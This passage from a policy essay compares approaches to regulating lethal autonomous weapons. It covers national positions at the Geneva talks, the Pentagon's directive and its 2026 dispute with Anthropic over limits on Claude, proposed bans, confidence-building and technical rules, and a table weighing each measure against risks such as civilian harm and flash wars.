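Russia says existing law is enough. At the September meeting, its delegate said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He accepted that humans should control them, but wanted each state to decide how. He also called it counterproductive to discuss the subject in any other forum. Keeping the talks in the current forum would preserve Russia's veto. The Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the November talks to prevent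 tougher limits.

The United States also opposes new binding rules and considers existing law sufficient. Israel joined both countries in opposing the November proposal, according to a Reuters report cited in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

China's position is less clear. In September, its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to all, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

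According to LB.ua, Ukraine either supported a protocol or was prepared to accept one. This is some evidence that a country fighting for survival can accept limits, though Ukraine may also expect a binding protocol to fail.

Treaty supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as states did with landmines in the 1990s. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reported in March that In den Bosch had raised this possibility, and that European countries had recently left the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. A treaty is hard to keep when people expect a war and the most likely enemy hasn't joined. A breakaway treaty could still dampen a flash war between a member and a non-member, since one side's restraint can be enough.

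### US policy in 2026

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on these weapons. The version of 25 January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The 2023 version seems to remain in force, and Sari (2026) still cites it in a paper on target selection.

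The directive addresses the flash-war problem more directly than the Geneva text does. One of its stated purposes is to make failures that lead to unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. It also requires tests against enemies who adapt, and a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the planned time and area must stop or request operator input. But the directive is the Pentagon's own policy for itself, and the Pentagon can change it.

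In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. He started Swarm Forge, a project to find new ways of using AI in combat, and gave officials 180 days to add language allowing "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services.

That phrase led to the dispute with Anthropic. The company did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February Hegseth demanded that it drop both limits. Chief executive Dario Amodei refused, partly because he thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier could not dictate how the military operated. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump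 ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

One company's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon can buy from another. Claude analyses intelligence and helps with plans, which is very different from steering a drone. But the dispute showed how few other limits there are. If contracts allow any lawful use, the only remaining limits are the law, which the United States does not want to extend, and a directive that the Pentagon can change on its own.

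### A treaty first

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want binding rules before armies come to depend on these weapons. The ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and for limits on the rest. In its paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) proposes restricting those other weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A bridge becomes a military objective only through its use or position, which is the kind of thing software judges badly.

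Such rules would help most where civilians and fighters are mixed. They are also fairly simple, which makes them easier to defend in public than a test score. They would do little about the false labels and hurried approvals behind the Minab strike, because people chose that target.

Altmann and Sauer also want a ban, but largely for the sake of stability, so their reasons apply to two swarms meeting over an empty sea as much as to an attack on a town. Their ban would exempt most missile defences, which they class as automatic rather than autonomous. In theory, it is the most complete answer to a flash war, but the states with the best swarms would have to give them up without a reliable way to check that their rivals had done the same.

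### The great powers first

Christian Ruhl's 2022 report for Founders Pledge gives first priority to confidence-building measures among the great powers. A war between them would kill far more people than autonomous weapons do now, and only a few governments need to agree on how their drones behave near each other. These measures also let armies keep their weapons, so Russia and the United States would have to concede much less than under a treaty.

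The argument about scale depends on a probability that nobody knows. Take the earlier illustration, in which a clash between machines led to nuclear war with a chance of one in 10,000 a year, and suppose that the war killed 100 million people. The expected toll is

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 deaths a year.

If the chance were one in ten million, the expected toll would be ten, which would not justify putting nearly everything into preventing escalation, as the first figure would. The effect of an agreement is uncertain too, and only the deaths it would prevent should count in its favour.

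Measures such as a hotline between Washington and Beijing also do not protect most of the people whom autonomous weapons might kill soon, including farmers in Sudan.

### Technical rules first

Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should base rules on how AI models behave rather than rely on general policy alone. They would single out weapons that use modern AI to choose targets or make battlefield decisions, since these fail in ways that older automatic weapons do not. They also want AI researchers involved throughout the rulemaking process.

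A regulator who took this approach might require an army to retest a weapon before moving it from forest to desert and after each software update. One government can do that without waiting for 127 others. In a note on the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly describes procurement as the stage at which armies put such conditions into practice.

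Of these priorities, only technical rules are aimed mainly at weapons already in use. They also fit the evidence best, because the faults they address are known. They have two drawbacks. No army can test its weapons against the enemy's secret software, so good test results are a poor guide to how the weapons will behave against that enemy in combat. And if fear of losses and failures restrains leaders, reliable weapons may make it easier to go to war.

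### No new treaty

The states that oppose a treaty reasonably point out that existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that cannot distinguish them from fighters, whatever weapon is used. A treaty that nobody can verify might also restrain only the states that meant to behave well.

But existing law does not settle how much human control is enough. If each state decides for itself, as Russia wants, a state that is losing a war may accept less control. Austria's delegate warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches". Existing law also has no rule about how close two swarms may come or when they must stop shooting. States can oppose a treaty and still agree to such rules separately, and the United States and China have begun to talk about some of them. If states reject these rules too, preventing a flash war will depend on each army's own caution.

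### Comparing the measures

The entries in this table are judgments that assume armies comply. "Approval for every attack" exempts defences against incoming missiles and drones.

| Measure | Civilian harm | Flash war | Mass killing | Easier wars | Seized power | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | Strong help | Little help | Strong help against states, less against armed groups | Little help | Helps if it covers police | Little help |
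| Limits on time, area and number of attacks | Helps | Helps if they cover the whole force | Some help | Little help | Little help | Helps |
| Approval for every attack | Helps if people check carefully | Slows it, and stops it if people refuse often enough | Helps | Some help | Some help | Helps |
| Confidence-building between rivals | Little help | Helps, mostly before a crisis | None | Little help | None | Some help, through shared accident reports |
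| Testing and other technical rules | Helps | Fewer false starts, little effect on replies | None | May make it worse | None | Some help |
| Existing law only | Depends on each army | None | Already illegal | None | None | None |

Current diplomacy is weakest on mass killing and seizures of power. Armenia regretted in September that the revised draft did not cover the transfer of these weapons or their diversion to others, which is how armed groups might get them. The CCW also covers war but not policing. Human Rights Watch wants human rights law included, which would matter to protesters facing their own government's drones. A ruler planning a coup would ignore any treaty, but a ban could make it harder to buy the weapons openly beforehand.

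### Where the two aims meet and where they conflict

Limits on time, area and number of attacks help protect civilians and prevent escalation. A patrol drone that may search ten square kilometres for 20 minutes and fire twice can surprise fewer villagers, and return fire fewer times, than a drone without those limits. Records of each attack serve both aims too, since a court and a rival government would ask much the same questions about it. These rules deserve priority partly because people who disagree about how likely a flash war is can still support them.

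A treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people but allows those that target military objects would protect people best, but it conflicts most clearly with preventing escalation. It would permit drones that hunt other drones, tanks and submarines, and these drones are the weapons most likely to meet each other. It would also allow a swarm to sink a warship with 200 sailors aboard, because a warship is a military object, and those deaths could widen a war.

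A ban of this kind might even increase the number of such weapons, as armies moved money from forbidden drones to permitted ones. In the earlier example, a false shot had a chance of one in 100,000 per encounter, and 100,000 encounters gave a 63% chance of at least one. If the ban doubled the number of encounters, the chance would rise to

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000 ≈ 86%.

That is a reason to add limits for fights between machines, and a poor reason to drop the protection for people.

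A rule against escalation can also lead to civilian deaths. If every weapon needed approval before firing, an interceptor might miss a Shahed drone heading for an apartment block. An exception for defences against incoming weapons avoids most of this harm with little risk of escalation, as long as it does not extend to firing back at the source of an attack.

Some campaigners may also fear that rules for encounters between drones would make the weapons seem acceptable and weaken the case for a ban. The two efforts compete for donors' money and ministers' attention, though not necessarily for the same people, since naval officers can discuss distances between drones while lawyers in Geneva discuss targets. Governments could combine the two under the new mandate, which covers "other possible measures" besides humanitarian law. A government worried about flash wars could use those words before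 2028 to propose a minimum distance between rival swarms or a limit on return fire.
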